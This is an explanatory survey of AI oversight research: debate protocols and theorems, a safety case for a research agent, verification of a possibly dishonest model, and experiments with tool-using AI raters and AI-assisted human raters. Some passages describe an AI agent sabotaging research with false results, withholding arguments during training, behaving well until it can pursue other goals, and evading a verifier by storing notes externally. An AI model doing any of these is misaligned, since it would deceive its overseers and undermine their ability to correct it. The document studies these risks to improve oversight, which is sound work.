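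Suppose Alice splits the ledger into 32 blocks, and Bob knows that one of the 32 subtotals is wrong but not which. He gives each a probability of 31/32, or about 97%, of being right. Together these probabilities imply one expected error, so they accurately state his doubt. Alice could gain by disputing them only if she knew which subtotals were right, and she doesn't know either. The proof relies on computational indistinguishability, meaning that no feasible computation can tell two situations apart. If Alice cannot distinguish the false subclaim from the true ones, Bob loses nothing by being unable to do so. Alice gains little by obfuscating again in the next round, because Bob's probability will be off by at most 1/q², where q is the number of subclaims, or about one in a thousand with 32 subclaims.

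The theorem establishes that an honest debater can win without vastly more computing power than its opponent. It requires the argument to be stable, meaning that small changes in the probabilities don't change the conclusion. An argument that depends on 32 subclaims all being true is not stable. If each has a 31/32 (about 97%) chance of being true and they are independent, the chance that all are true is (31/32)³², or about 36%. So Alice may be unable to establish a true conclusion if her only argument for it depends on every one of many subclaims. She would do better with several independent lines of evidence, because a small doubt about one subclaim would then make little difference. She must also know how to answer the subclaims herself, and the judge must still decide the final, small question correctly.

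### When the judge makes mistakes

A dishonest debater can exploit even a very reliable judge by steering the debate to a question the judge will get wrong. In a variant of the earlier example, both debaters can add up the list of 1,024 numbers. The judge can read 99.9% of the list correctly and misreads only one number, a smudged 51 that looks like 57. Alice overstates the total by 6 and always puts the excess in the half that contains the smudged number. Bob correctly disputes that half each time. After ten rounds only the smudged number is left, and the judge reads it as 57 and rules for Alice.

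People who judge research or legal arguments will have many such exceptions, and the same ones may affect most people. Researchers at the UK AI Security Institute have considered how a protocol might handle this systematic error. One approach is to assume that people are usually right about the kinds of questions they normally face, and look for protocols that report uncertainty when a debate produces questions too unlike those. Such a protocol would not correct the judge's mistake, but it could warn developers not to train on the verdict.

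*An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, 2025) is the institute's fullest account of how developers might use debate, and it still assumes good human judgment. It considers an AI agent that does research inside an AI company and might sabotage the work, for example by producing false results. A safety case is a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use. To make one for this agent, the developer would have to show that the agent has learned to play the debate game well, that playing well makes it mostly honest, that it stays mostly honest in use, and that the company can tolerate its remaining mistakes.

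A theorem about debate mainly helps to show that an agent that plays well will be honest. To show that the agent has learned to play well, the developer also needs evidence that it did not avoid certain winning arguments during training. An agent might avoid them to stop training from reinforcing them, for instance if they were counterarguments it did not want people to know about. UK AISI says in its summary of the work that its researchers do not know how to get robust evidence of this, though they have several early ideas. One is to keep training one debater, Bob, while holding the other, Alice, fixed. If Alice's reward barely falls, she was probably not relying on Bob to hold back winning arguments.

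The remaining parts of the argument depend on how the company uses the agent. After deployment, the company continues to score the agent's work through debate and train it on the results. The agent does its research in a datacenter with no outside connection, which the company resets after each task. A separately trained checker then debates the agent's paper several times, and the company uses the paper only if it passes every time. Repeating the debate protects less if every debate has the same blind spot, as with the panels of similar AI judges described earlier. The plan also excludes questions that involve value judgments and concentrates on areas where the researchers expect less systematic human bias. Even with these restrictions, UK AISI does not think a strong argument for alignment can currently be made this way.

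### Checking a model that may be lying

Debate needs at least one of the two models to argue for the right answer. Developers may not be able to count on this, particularly if both models come from the same training process. In October 2026, Guan and colleagues published a protocol that works with a single model and does not assume the model is honest. It relies on the judge being able to save the model's state and restore it later, which is possible with software but not with a human witness.

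Suppose 700 of 1,024 records comply with a rule, and a model judges each record and reports whether a majority comply. To report that there is no majority, a dishonest model would have to change at least 188 verdicts, or about 18%. A person who checked six records at random would find a false verdict about 70% of the time, and one who checked 35 would find one more than 99.9% of the time.

Random checks work only if the model cannot tailor its answers to them. The verifier therefore saves the model's state after the model has reached its verdicts, asks about one record, then restores the saved state and asks about another. The model has no memory of the first question, so it cannot adjust its second answer to fit the first. The model must also encode its work so that the verifier can test whether the reported result follows from the verdicts without repeating the whole calculation.

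Guan and colleagues prove that a correct answer always passes, while an incorrect one passes with a probability of at most one in three, however much computing power the model has. Repeating the protocol can make this probability arbitrarily small. After a one-time preparation, the verifier must read the question and answer and obtain a number of trusted judgments proportional to 1/ε, where ε is the share of judgments that could change without changing the result. An earlier protocol by Chen, Kalai and Xi also didn't need an honest model, but it required more work from the verifier.

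The theorem applies only to computations that are robust in this sense. Some such restriction is unavoidable, because earlier results show that arbitrary computations that call on human judgment or another black box cannot be checked efficiently. The majority verdict on 1,024 records is robust, but the sum of 1,024 numbers is not, because changing any one number changes the total. Guan and colleagues' example of finding which laws a company has broken may not be robust either, because a single email could decide the answer and a few random checks would probably miss it.

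The experiment used computations that could tolerate many errors. The largest would have consulted a digit classifier about 67 million times if run directly, but the verifier typically needed about 76 consultations to reduce the chance of accepting a wrong answer to one in a trillion. The arithmetic of random checks implies that 76 are enough only if the result would stay the same with roughly 30% of the classifier's answers wrong. The verifier saved time only on computations with more than about seven million consultations, and at the largest size it took an eighth as long as running the computation directly.

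The guarantee no longer holds if the model can keep notes somewhere the verifier does not restore, such as an outside server. The model must also carry out the whole computation, so the protocol does not help when the version people can judge is too long for any model to complete. The same situation forces debaters to split a question and exposes them to obfuscated arguments.

### Irving and Yudkowsky

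Irving, now chief scientist of the research organization Resolution, debated the prospects for scalable oversight with Eliezer Yudkowsky in August 2026. Yudkowsky founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and has long warned that AI could cause human extinction. According to gustaf's record of the event, *Transcript* (2026), Yudkowsky began by saying that aligning superintelligence was beyond the reach of "current human institutions or their close neighbors". Irving signaled strong disagreement, which the two had agreed to show by how high they raised a hand.

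Yudkowsky's reasons concern the goals that training produces. *The Problem* (Bensinger, tanagrabeast and colleagues, 2025), which he co-wrote, argues that a superintelligent system would very probably pursue goals of its own and that current methods would very probably give it the wrong ones. He also considers it circular to ask AI to solve this problem, because a system capable of solving it would already be too capable to trust. These arguments challenge the assumption in debate that both players are trying to win. A model with other goals might play well throughout training because that served those goals, then behave differently once it could act on them.

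Irving told 80,000 Hours that AI development should slow down now, and that he knows of no strong argument that the companies' mixture of oversight, character training and monitoring will be enough. He is hopeful partly because researchers can pursue several lines of work at once, and only a few need to succeed. He also expects theory to reveal some failures before anyone builds the systems in which they would occur, and he thinks AI can speed up this theoretical work because a computer can check proofs. A model that starts out close enough to good behavior might help keep its successors well behaved as it supervises their training, though Irving says nobody knows how close it would have to be.

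Paul Christiano, who worked on both the original debate paper and the study of obfuscated arguments, thinks no single current approach has better than even odds of letting people control superintelligence (Patel 2026, *Paul Christiano*).

Irving has proposed testing oversight methods by writing down a simplified mathematical model of a superintelligence, as a collection of very powerful heuristics, and trying to prove that a method would supervise it reliably. He told 80,000 Hours that "currently you absolutely cannot do that" for any method now in use. The existing theorems do not meet his test because such a system need not play optimally, argue in stable steps or confine itself to robust computations.

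## Experiments that give AI raters search and code execution

The theorems about debate assume a judge who applies a fixed procedure without error. Real raters make mistakes, and only experiments can show whether tools reduce them. In the simplest experiments, a language model replaces the human rater. It judges the same answers with and without search or code execution, and researchers check its verdicts against known correct answers.

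### Early systems

An ordinary reward model scores answers from memory, so it cannot look up a fact or run a program. In *Tool-Augmented Reward Modeling*, Li, Chai and colleagues (2023) trained a reward model called Themis to use seven tools, including a calculator, a calendar, a translator and Google search. Themis first decides whether a tool would help and what input to give it. It then reads the result, writes out its reasoning and scores the answer.

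Given one good and one bad answer, Themis scored the good one higher 93.3% of the time, compared with 75.6% for a plain reward model built from the same language model. The gains were largest where the tool's output nearly determined which answer was right. Accuracy rose from 34% to 91% on translations and from 84% to 100% on calendar questions. On questions that Wikipedia could answer, the plain model was already right 93% of the time, and the tool added less than a percentage point. With Google search, accuracy fell from 72% to 65%. Search results need more interpretation than a calendar date, and the seven-billion-parameter model in Themis may have been too weak to interpret them well. A version with 33 billion parameters reached 74%.

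In 2024 Jerry Wei and colleagues at Google DeepMind introduced the Search-Augmented Factuality Evaluator (SAFE), which uses a language model to check long factual texts. According to The Decoder, the model splits a text into single facts that make sense on their own and decides which are relevant to the question. It then searches Google for evidence on each relevant fact and judges whether the results support it.

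Wei and colleagues claimed "superhuman rating performance" for this kind of system. SAFE agreed with human annotators on 72% of about 16,000 facts, according to Maginative's *Google DeepMind's New Research Shows LLMs Can Outperform Humans in Fact-Checking*. In a sample of 100 disagreements, SAFE was right 76 times, according to VentureBeat's *Google DeepMind unveils superhuman AI system that excels in fact checking*. If that sample is typical, SAFE was right and the annotators wrong on about 21% of all the facts (0.76 × 28%), while the annotators were right and SAFE wrong on at most 7%. SAFE's accuracy was therefore at least 14 percentage points higher than the annotators'. Its overall accuracy can't be calculated from these figures, because SAFE and the annotators may have made the same mistakes on some of the facts where they agreed.

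The AI researcher Gary Marcus objected that "superhuman" might only mean better than an underpaid crowd worker, and compared the claim to calling the chess software of 1985 superhuman. He was not disputing that SAFE beat these annotators, but he doubted that they represent the best humans can do. Professional fact-checkers set a higher standard. Stanford's *AI Chatbots Struggle at Fact-Checking, but Curated Evidence Can Help* reports that 15 models did poorly at predicting the verdicts of PolitiFact's professionals on more than 6,000 political claims. The models had to choose among six labels from "True" to "Pants on Fire", which is harder than deciding whether a source supports a single fact, so this result does not contradict the one for SAFE.

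SAFE also missed evidence because it read only the short snippets that Google displays. *How Does Response Length Affect Long-Form Factuality* (2025) gives the example of a statement that Antonio Gasalla had appeared in numerous plays. Several paragraphs of his Wikipedia page support it, but none of the snippets did so explicitly, and SAFE marked it as unsupported. Another checker, BAFE, which runs one search instead of five and examines the top results more carefully, agreed with human annotators more often than SAFE did.

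### The same answers judged with and without tools

*Can External Validation Tools Improve Annotation Quality for LLM-as-a-Judge?* (Findeis, Weers and colleagues, 2025), a study from Cambridge and Apple, is the most direct test of whether tools improve AI feedback. Its system compares two answers to the same request. A language model first responds to a few set questions about each answer, such as whether running code might help or whether the text contains facts that a web search could check. The system uses these responses to decide which of three tools to run. The first is a fact checker adapted from SAFE, the second has a model write and run tests on a program, and the third uses the same software as the second to check mathematics. The model then sees both answers and the tools' findings, and picks the better answer. If no tool seems useful, the system uses the verdict of a plain AI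 rater.

Search and code execution are only partly independent of the model that uses them. The text of a web page and the output of a program come from outside the model, but the model still decides whether the page supports a claim and writes the tests for the program. It can therefore misread the page or test for the wrong thing.

To measure accuracy, Findeis and colleagues needed pairs of answers in which they knew the better one. For long factual texts, they had a model write two answers to each of 100 questions and then inserted one to three errors, such as a wrong name or date, into one of the answers by hand. In one pair, for example, the worse answer gives the Leaning Tower of Pisa nine stories instead of eight. For hard programming, they paired a known correct solution to each of 310 competition problems with a program by OpenAI's GPT-4 that failed. For mathematics, they paired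 the later model GPT-4o's wrong answers to 116 school-level word problems with the reference solutions. Public lists of errors in the source dataset showed that two of the reference solutions were wrong, and the researchers found no others when they solved the remaining problems themselves.

The plain raters used one of two prompts. The simple prompt asks only for the better answer, while the more elaborate ArenaHard prompt also has the rater write its own answer first. The table shows how often raters chose the correct answer, including on a second mathematics test, RewardMATH, which has 483 problems.

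| Task | Rater | Without tools | With tools |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long factual answers | GPT-4o, simple prompt | 63% | 81% |
| Long factual answers | GPT-4o, elaborate prompt | 78% | 80% |
| Hard programs | GPT-3.5, simple prompt | 31% | 71% |
| Hard programs | GPT-4o, elaborate prompt | 38% | 72% |
| RewardMATH | GPT-4o, simple prompt | 75% | 93% |
| RewardMATH | GPT-4o, elaborate prompt | 88% | 93% |

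On the same task, the GPT-4o raters reach almost the same accuracy with tools whichever prompt they started from. The system rarely fell back on the plain rater in these areas (on at most 2.2% of pairs), so the prompt hardly affected its verdicts. The gain from tools therefore depends mostly on how inaccurate the plain rater was. On long factual answers, a better prompt alone raised accuracy by 15 points, and tools then added two more, equal to two of the dataset's 100 pairs.

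Three human annotators also judged the factual pairs. They chose the correct answer about 77% of the time when they expressed a preference, but called 18% of the pairs ties. Counting each tie as half right would lower their score to about 72%. The system with tools did better than the annotators, but GPT-4o with the elaborate prompt and no tools also did slightly better than them. With only 100 pairs, differences of a few points could easily be due to chance.

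### Why the plain raters did worse than guessing

On the hard programming problems, the plain raters chose the correct program only 26% to 42% of the time, below the 50% expected from guessing. Findeis and colleagues suggest that the raters favored work resembling their own (self-enhancement bias). The raters were GPT models, and GPT-4 wrote all the wrong programs, while the correct ones came from an existing collection. *SAGE* (2025) found the same tendency on factual questions. When GPT-3.5 judged its own answers without a search engine, it rated 81% of them correct. With search, it rated 64% correct, close to the 63% they scored against reference solutions.

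Running the program can correct a systematic error like this where voting cannot, because the program's output does not depend on whose style the code resembles. One competition problem asks for the smallest number that is at least as large as a given number and whose digits repeat with a set period. For 1234 and a period of two, the answer is 1313. If a program simply repeats the first two digits, a rater reading tidy code might miss the mistake, but a single run would print 1212, which is too small.

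However, the choice of problems probably exaggerates the benefit of the tools. Every pair contains a failed attempt by GPT-4 in a style that the raters preferred. In training, a rater usually compares two answers from the same model, so neither would have this advantage. The plain rater would then probably do better than 38%, leaving fewer errors for the tools to correct.

Mathematics gave mixed results. On RewardMATH, tools raised accuracy to 93% with either prompt. On the 116 word problems, the system with tools was right only about 56% of the time, and GPT-4o with the elaborate prompt and no tools did better. One of these problems suggests why running code might not help. Carlos spends $90 planting a lemon tree that earns him $7.50 a year after costs, and the question is how many years will pass before he starts earning money. GPT-4o answered 12, because 90 / 7.5 = 12. The reference solution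 is 13, because in year 12 he only breaks even. Both answers use the same arithmetic, so running the calculation doesn't show which is right.

Tools lowered the raters' accuracy on simple programming tasks by up to nine points. The plain GPT-4 raters were already right more than 97% of the time, so there was little to gain, and Findeis and colleagues suspect that running code introduced new mistakes. It therefore makes sense to check the plain rater's accuracy on each kind of task before adding a tool.

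For general conversation and safety questions, the system fell back on the plain rater 74% of the time and lost less than two points of accuracy. Findeis and colleagues inspected 30 of these questions on which the system had used a tool and chosen wrongly. In nine, it had picked an unsuitable tool. Given a dangerous request, it sometimes fact-checked both answers and chose the more accurate one when it should have chosen the one that refused. In 18 cases, the plain rater had also chosen wrongly. None of the 30 came from the hard programming, factual or mathematical tests, so they do not explain the errors on those tasks.

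The fixed sequence of steps was important to the gains. When the researchers gave GPT-4o a search engine and a code interpreter and let it decide how to use them, its accuracy did not noticeably improve on any of the four datasets tested. They also ran Themis on several of their datasets, and it scored between 48.0% and 49.5%, no better than guessing. They could not rule out a mistake in their setup, and the datasets lacked the ready-made tests that Themis needs to check code.

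### Newer models judging the work of agents

Models have become much better at using tools since GPT-4o. An agent may now edit a spreadsheet, update a database or build a game, and its written account of what it did may be wrong. *A Survey on Agent-as-a-Judge* (You, Cai and colleagues, 2026) explains that a rater that only reads the account can miss such errors, because the decisive evidence may be in a file or a running program. Code execution and search are the most common tools among the judges surveyed, but the survey's comparison of five leading systems on standard preference tests found uneven gains.

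In *AJ-Bench*, Shi, Wang and colleagues (2026) collected 516 records of agents' work and restored the files, databases and office documents as the agents had left them, so that a rater could inspect them. They scored raters by F1, which combines how many successes a rater recognizes with how often it is right when it reports a success. The main comparison gave tools to only two models. With tools, GPT-5 mini's score rose from 59% to 72% and DeepSeek V3.2's from 64% to 77%. GPT-5 mini gained 31 points on slide presentations but fewer than two on databases. The best rater without tools, Gemini 3 Pro, scored 75%, so tools let a weaker model catch up with a stronger one. However, a rater that approved everything in a set with equal numbers of successes and failures would get an F1 of 67%, so the scores are less impressive than they look.

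Other models lost accuracy when they had tools. In *AgentHorizon* (Lù, Vattikonda and colleagues, 2026), people recorded themselves doing pairs of similar computer tasks. The researchers swapped the instructions so that each recording showed competent work on the wrong request. In one example, the instructions were to draw a logo with a triangle, but the recording shows someone drawing a pentagon. Raters either received the whole recording or used software tools to search through it. The table gives the average of their accuracy on successes and their accuracy on failures for the harder tasks.

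| Rater | Whole recording at once | Searching it with tools |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 68.6% | 80.9% |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 66.5% | 69.2% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 77.4% | 77.7% |
| Qwen 3.6 27B | 77.6% | 70.4% |
| Qwen 3.6 35B-A3B | 69.5% | 64.6% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 60.1% | 46.8% |

With tools, GPT-5.5 became better at both accepting good work and rejecting bad work. Qwen 3.6 27B caught slightly more failures, but the share of successful recordings it accepted fell from 94% to 75%. The tools gave both models a different way to read the recording but no new evidence, so this experiment tests how well a model can search more than the value of outside evidence. The models also used different software, which may account for some of the differences in their results.

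*Interaction-as-a-Judge* (Chi, Hsu and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to testing the effect of new evidence, because its raters operated the finished product. Models played computer games that agents had written and checked whether specific features worked, such as whether an enemy dies when the player jumps on it. With GPT 5.6 Sol as the rater, playing the game raised the share of broken features it identified from 63.0% to 71.1%. It recognized working features about equally well either way (91.0% and 92.1%). The model could read the code in both cases, so the gain came from seeing how the game behaved.

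Chi and colleagues also asked raters to predict which of two websites a user had preferred. Gemini 3 Flash was right 65.6% of the time from the code alone, 67.6% with a screenshot and 69.1% after using the sites. GPT 5.6 Luna did no better after using them. A user may not like a website that works, and using the site gives a rater only some of the evidence about the user's taste.

### Disagreement as a cheap warning

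Running tools on every output is expensive, so it would help to know which outputs are likely to be wrong. Gorbett and Jana (2026), in *Cross-Model Disagreement as a Label-Free Correctness Signal*, have a second model read the first model's answer and measure how surprising it finds each token, a word or part of a word. If the second model gives the T tokens of the answer probabilities p₁ to p_T, then

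surprise = (p₁ × p₂ × … × p_T)^(−1/T).

Suppose the question is when the United States entered the Second World War, and the first model confidently answers 1942 instead of 1941. If the second model gives "1942" a probability of 2%, the surprise is 50. At 80%, it would be only 1.25. This takes little compute because the second model does not have to write anything.

On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, a wrong answer had a higher surprise score than a right one 73% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. The first model's own uncertainty was higher for the wrong answer only 59% of the time, because it is low when the model is confidently wrong. Asking the second model whether an answer was correct worked little better than guessing. The second model did not have to be stronger than the first on MMLU, since models of similar size from different companies worked as well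 as pairs with a large gap in ability. This is encouraging for oversight of models that have no stronger supervisor, although a stronger second model did help on open-ended trivia questions.

The signal is much weaker for arithmetic word problems, at 62%. Having the second model solve the problem and comparing the two answers reached 90% on most of the same pairs of models, but took more computation. The signal also fails when both models lack the same knowledge. For one pair on trivia questions, the score was 42%, so wrong answers tended to surprise the second model less than right ones. All the models had eight billion parameters or fewer, and the signal could be weaker for more accurate models, which have been found to make correlated errors. Since surprise still depends on a model's judgment, it is probably best used to select outputs for a tool or a person to check.

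### Where the correct answers come from

All these experiments need a reference answer. Findeis and colleagues planted errors or used programs that had failed, and they mostly avoided questions on which experts disagree. Their results therefore show that tools can make an AI rater more accurate on questions with a settled answer. They do not show that the gain would last in training, or that a person who reads the same findings would judge better. Google DeepMind tested whether people would judge better separately, with its fact-checking assistant.

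Reference answers become harder to obtain as the work becomes more specialized. *DeepFact* (2026) found that experts in the relevant fields were unreliable at labeling the claims in long research reports written by AI. It therefore treats each label as provisional. An AI checker that disagrees with a label can present its evidence, and the label changes if that evidence is stronger. This can correct experts' mistakes, but it also means that the systems being tested help determine the answers used to grade them. The checkers can compare claims only with published research, and they cannot run new experiments to settle claims that the research does not address or on which it is divided.

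## Experiments that give human raters AI assistance

Raters who read an AI assistant's findings may judge more accurately, ignore the findings, or repeat the assistant's mistakes. Researchers often study this with the sandwiching design described earlier, in which non-experts work with a more capable model and researchers compare their answers with those of experts.

### People in conversation with a model

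Bowman and colleagues ran the first sandwiching experiment with two multiple-choice tests. MMLU consists of exam questions from many fields, and QuALITY consists of questions about stories of around 5,000 words. Participants could question a chat model with 52 billion parameters that often made mistakes. On QuALITY, they had five minutes per question, too little time to read the story.

| Who answered | MMLU | QuALITY |
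|---|---|---|
| People alone | 57.2% | 48.6% |
| Model alone, using the best of several methods | 65.6% | 66.9% |
| People with the model | 75.4% | 76.8% |
| Weighted vote of four people with the model | 78.0% | 86.0% |
| Experts (published estimates) | 90.0% | 93.5% |

Participants did better with the model's help than either they or the model did alone. On MMLU, some asked about each option in a fresh conversation to see whether the model contradicted itself. On QuALITY, they asked for quotations and looked them up in the story.

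The experiment was small, with 100 questions and four people per test in each condition. For each test, Bowman and colleagues excluded a fifth person who did far better alone than the others and also outperformed the model, since sandwiching needs people who know less than the model. They also showed participants the correct answer after each question, which is impossible when nobody knows the answer. Participants were sometimes too confident. On MMLU, only 81% of the answers the group gave with its maximum confidence of 99% were right.

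*Confirmation Bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2026) reanalyzed the conversations and suggested a simpler explanation for part of the gain. Participants may have answered the questions they knew and accepted the model's answers on the rest. Suppose a person knows 40 answers out of 100 and the model is right on 65% of the other 60. Together they get 79 right, even if the person never catches a model mistake. Once the model knows everything the person knows, this strategy does no better than the model alone.

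On MMLU, participants sent an average of 4.5 messages before a correct answer and 5.6 before a wrong one, and they were most accurate when they sent none. This fits the simpler explanation, but hard questions could also lead to both longer conversations and more mistakes. The simpler explanation does not work for QuALITY, because participants could not have known the answers beforehand. Recchia and colleagues also found no link between conversation length and accuracy on QuALITY. The quotations may have mattered more there, because participants could check them against the story.

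Recchia and colleagues then ran two experiments of their own, using questions with two options. In the preliminary one, 192 people could chat with GPT-3.5 before answering. The model alone was right 75% of the time, and people who chatted with it 69%. Another group also read the model's arguments for both options and was right 73% of the time, which was not significantly different from the model's score.

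In the main experiment, people had more time and could use outside sources. The researchers hired 106 freelancers to answer 48 questions on contract law, evidence law, surgery and translation involving Lojban, an invented language. For each question, participants read an answer by GPT-4 and then spent about 20 minutes doing research online. They knew that GPT-4's answers were usually but not always right. Half of them also received a list of questions that GPT-4 had written to help them check its answer.

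GPT-4's answers were right 75% of the time. Participants with the list were right 73% of the time and those without it 74%, so after about 16 hours of research each, they did no better than if they had accepted every GPT-4 answer. They did improve on the guesses they made before seeing GPT-4's answer, roughly tripling the odds they gave the correct option.

After their research, participants became more confident in GPT-4's answer even when it was wrong, though less so than when it was right. Many treated a failure to find contradicting evidence as support. One wrote of having "no choice but to lean towards the answer AI provided". Recchia and colleagues attribute this to confirmation bias, the tendency to favor information that fits existing beliefs. For the answers GPT-4 got wrong, experts thought only 39% of its suggested research questions were likely to lead a non-expert toward the right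 answer.

### Debate before human judges

Debate is meant to counter this bias by giving the judge the best case against each answer. Early results depended on what the debaters knew, according to the summary in Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*. In 2022, Alicia Parrish and colleagues found that short debates did not help people answer QuALITY questions. In 2023, Julian Michael and colleagues let debaters read a text that the judge could not see, and judges did better with debate than with consultancy, in which a single adviser argues for one answer. In 2024, Akbir Khan and colleagues found that debates between strong models also helped weaker judges in this setting, and that making the debaters more persuasive improved the results.

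Zachary Kenton and colleagues, also in 2024, used language models as judges. When the debaters had no text that was hidden from the judges, judges who read a debate did not consistently outperform judges who answered the question directly. In these experiments, debate seems to have helped mainly by giving judges information they lacked, so the results are less encouraging for disputes in which the judges already have the same evidence as the debaters.

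Later experiments tested people who started out with strong or mistaken beliefs. Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, recruited 34 people with mainstream views on COVID-19 and 34 with skeptical ones. The participants judged factual claims, such as whether cloth masks block fewer aerosols than surgical ones, before and after questioning AI advisers with access to reference sources. Debate raised their accuracy from 63.2% to 70.1%. With a single adviser assigned the right or wrong side at random, accuracy went from 61.4% to 60.0%. When participants were right at first and the single adviser argued for the wrong answer, about half of them ended up wrong.

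Carro and colleagues tested people's judgment of ten scientific and technological developments, such as supersonic aircraft and mirror life (organisms built from mirror-image molecules). They arranged for about half the participants to start with a false belief about the topic. Reading a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 raised accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%, while talking to a single adviser did not improve it. Combining participants' votes after the debate, with more weight for confident participants, raised accuracy to 65.3%. Having participants discuss the debate with one another did not improve accuracy further.

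Debate can help people, but both studies compare it with an adviser who argues for the wrong answer about half the time. A developer could instead ask a strong model for its best answer. Recchia and colleagues knew of no published test in which an oversight method helped human judges more than that answer did.

An AI judge may not need the debate either. Five commercial models answered Carro and colleagues' questions with 85% to 93% accuracy before reading any debate, far above the 57.6% that people reached after reading one. Some of this lead probably comes from the models' knowledge of the topics, because the researchers chose ones that most people know little about. On the COVID-19 claims, where people knew more, a standard AI judge that read the debate was 69.8% accurate, almost the same as people. AI judges instructed to imitate people with particular backgrounds and beliefs reached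 78.5%.

### Code review with an AI critic

A critic's objection to a program can be easier to check than an argument about law or medicine, because the rater can look at the relevant line and run the code. In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues at OpenAI (2024) trained a version of GPT-4, called CriticGPT, to review programs. They paid contractors to insert subtle bugs into code written by ChatGPT and describe each one, so the researchers knew what a good review should find. Contractors with a median of five years' Python experience then reviewed such code, spending about 50 minutes on each example.

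CriticGPT caught substantially more of the inserted bugs than the contractors did, and so did ChatGPT when the researchers prompted it to write reviews. McAleese and colleagues attribute the gap mainly to the contractors' shorter reviews, but also to their unfamiliarity with some of the software libraries. The contractors came from the group that rated ChatGPT's answers for training, and were not the best programmers OpenAI could have hired.

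Another test used bugs that ChatGPT had made itself and an earlier rater had spotted. Some contractors started with a CriticGPT review that they could edit. Their reviews were much more thorough than those of contractors working alone, but no more thorough than CriticGPT's own. Contractors often deleted its comments and less often added new ones, so they had little opportunity to find bugs it had missed.

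Deleting comments was useful because CriticGPT also reported problems that did not exist or did not matter. In one example, a program was supposed to open only files inside a folder called "/safedir", but it checked whether the file's path began with those characters, so it would also have accepted a file in "/safedir_private". CriticGPT found this serious flaw, but it also flagged that the program opened files only for reading, though the task required nothing else.

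Longer reviews identify more real bugs but also report more that don't exist. McAleese and colleagues could adjust how strongly CriticGPT favored length to balance thoroughness against false alarms. Contractors who edited its drafts achieved a better balance than CriticGPT alone did at any setting the researchers tried.

This explains an apparent disagreement about the result. McAleese and colleagues write that the human-AI pair went beyond what the model could achieve alone, while Jain and colleagues write that the pair did not exceed the AI's own performance. Jain and colleagues are right if only thoroughness counts, but the pair had an advantage once false alarms count as well. How much that advantage matters for training depends on how much harm a missed bug does compared with a falsely reported one, and McAleese and colleagues did not know which balance between the two would produce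 the best feedback.

The critic also found problems that raters had overlooked in ChatGPT's training data. The researchers ran it on answers that one rater had called "flawless" and, when it reported a problem, showed its critique to another person. In 24% of these cases, that person agreed that the problem substantially lowered the answer's rating. Second raters who checked "flawless" answers without a critic gave similarly low ratings in only 6% of cases. The comparison favors the critic somewhat, because the 24% covers only answers in which it had reported a problem. Some people who saw the critiques may also have accepted problems that the critic had invented.

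A smaller test measured directly whether critics help people reach the right verdict. Contractors had 20 minutes to pick the correct one of two solutions to a hard competition problem, one that passed the official tests and one that failed, without running the code. Reviews by an early version of the critic did not significantly improve their choices, because the critic missed the bugs too. When Findeis and colleagues let AI raters run tests on hard competition programs, accuracy rose from below 50% to about 70%. On such problems, running tests can reveal errors that people and critics miss when they only read the code.

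### Dividing the work between people and an AI rater

Google DeepMind's fact-checking study shows most clearly how people can improve on an AI rater that is more accurate than they are overall. In this study, by Jain and colleagues, individual online raters judged 75.1% of 1,918 sentences correctly, and the AI rater judged 87.7% correctly. The correct labels were the majority verdicts of three trained human fact-checkers. The paper reports the accuracy of the online raters' majority vote as 80.6% in the main text and 84.7% in an appendix, both below the AI's score.

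The AI rater was a version of Gemini 1.5 Pro trained on demonstrations by human fact-checkers. Like SAFE, it searched for evidence on each claim in a sentence. It then selected quotations, explained what they showed and gave a verdict. The researchers ran it 50 times on every sentence, discarded badly formatted attempts and took the most common verdict. Its confidence was the share of the remaining attempts that gave that verdict. For example, if it judged a sentence accurate in 30 of 40 usable attempts, its confidence was 75%.

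This number was informative because the AI was usually right when its attempts agreed and often wrong when they did not. Jain and colleagues therefore accepted the AI's verdict when its confidence was above 62% and used people's majority vote for the other 280 sentences. On those 280, the AI was right 60.5% of the time and unassisted people 71.3%. These sentences were harder for people too, but people's accuracy fell much less than the AI's.

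| Who judged the 280 uncertain sentences | Correct, out of 280 | Accuracy on all 1,918 |
|---|---|---|
| The AI rater | about 169 | 87.7% |
| Majority of unassisted people | about 200 | 89.3% |
| Majority of people shown search results and evidence | about 237 | 91.3% |

As with a tool of limited coverage, the overall accuracy is a weighted average. The AI settled 85.4% of the sentences with about 92.4% accuracy, and people judged the rest with 71.3% accuracy, which gives 0.854 × 92.4% + 0.146 × 71.3%, or about 89.3%. This is complementarity, and it requires people to be better than the AI only on sentences that the developer can identify in advance, not overall. The gain of 1.6 points may be slightly too high, because the researchers chose the 62% threshold on the same sentences they used to measure accuracy.

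### Why evidence helped and verdicts misled

Before the run that reached 91.3%, Jain and colleagues compared nine forms of assistance. They divided raters into separate groups averaging 72 people. One group worked without help, while the others saw different parts of the AI's output. The table shows how often individual raters were right on the 280 uncertain sentences. The 45% is calculated from the other figures.

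| What raters saw | When the AI's verdict was right | When it was wrong | All 280 sentences |
|---|---|---|---|
| No assistance | 71.3% | 61.5% | 67.3% |
| Search results and selected evidence | 79.3% | 64.0% | 73.3% |
| The same, plus the AI's reasoning and verdicts | 86% | about 45% | 69.8% |

Showing the AI's verdict and reasoning helped raters most when the AI was right. But the AI was wrong on about 111 of the 280 sentences, and on those the raters over-relied on it and did much worse than people without help. The large gain and the large loss nearly canceled out.

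Raters who saw evidence without a verdict had to reach their own conclusion. Suppose a sentence states that a bridge opened in 1932. One source gives 1932 as the year builders finished it, and another reports that it opened in 1933. If the AI confuses the two events and marks the sentence as accurate, a rater who sees the verdict may accept it and read no further. A rater who sees only the two quotations has to compare them and may notice the difference. The quotations are still useful even though the AI's reasoning is wrong. They also depend less on the model than its verdict does, because a program checked that each one appeared word for word in the search results.

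The AI's accuracy on these sentences was close to chance, so showing its verdicts was especially risky. Its selection of evidence still mattered, because raters who saw the search results without the selected quotations did about as well as people without help (68.7%). Showing the AI's verdict and confidence without evidence or reasoning also caused over-reliance. Raters who saw two opposing cases, as in a one-round debate, did not over-rely on the AI, but their accuracy was 64.9%, slightly but not significantly lower than that of unassisted raters. They had about twice as much text to read as any other group, and Jain and colleagues suspect that many ignored it.

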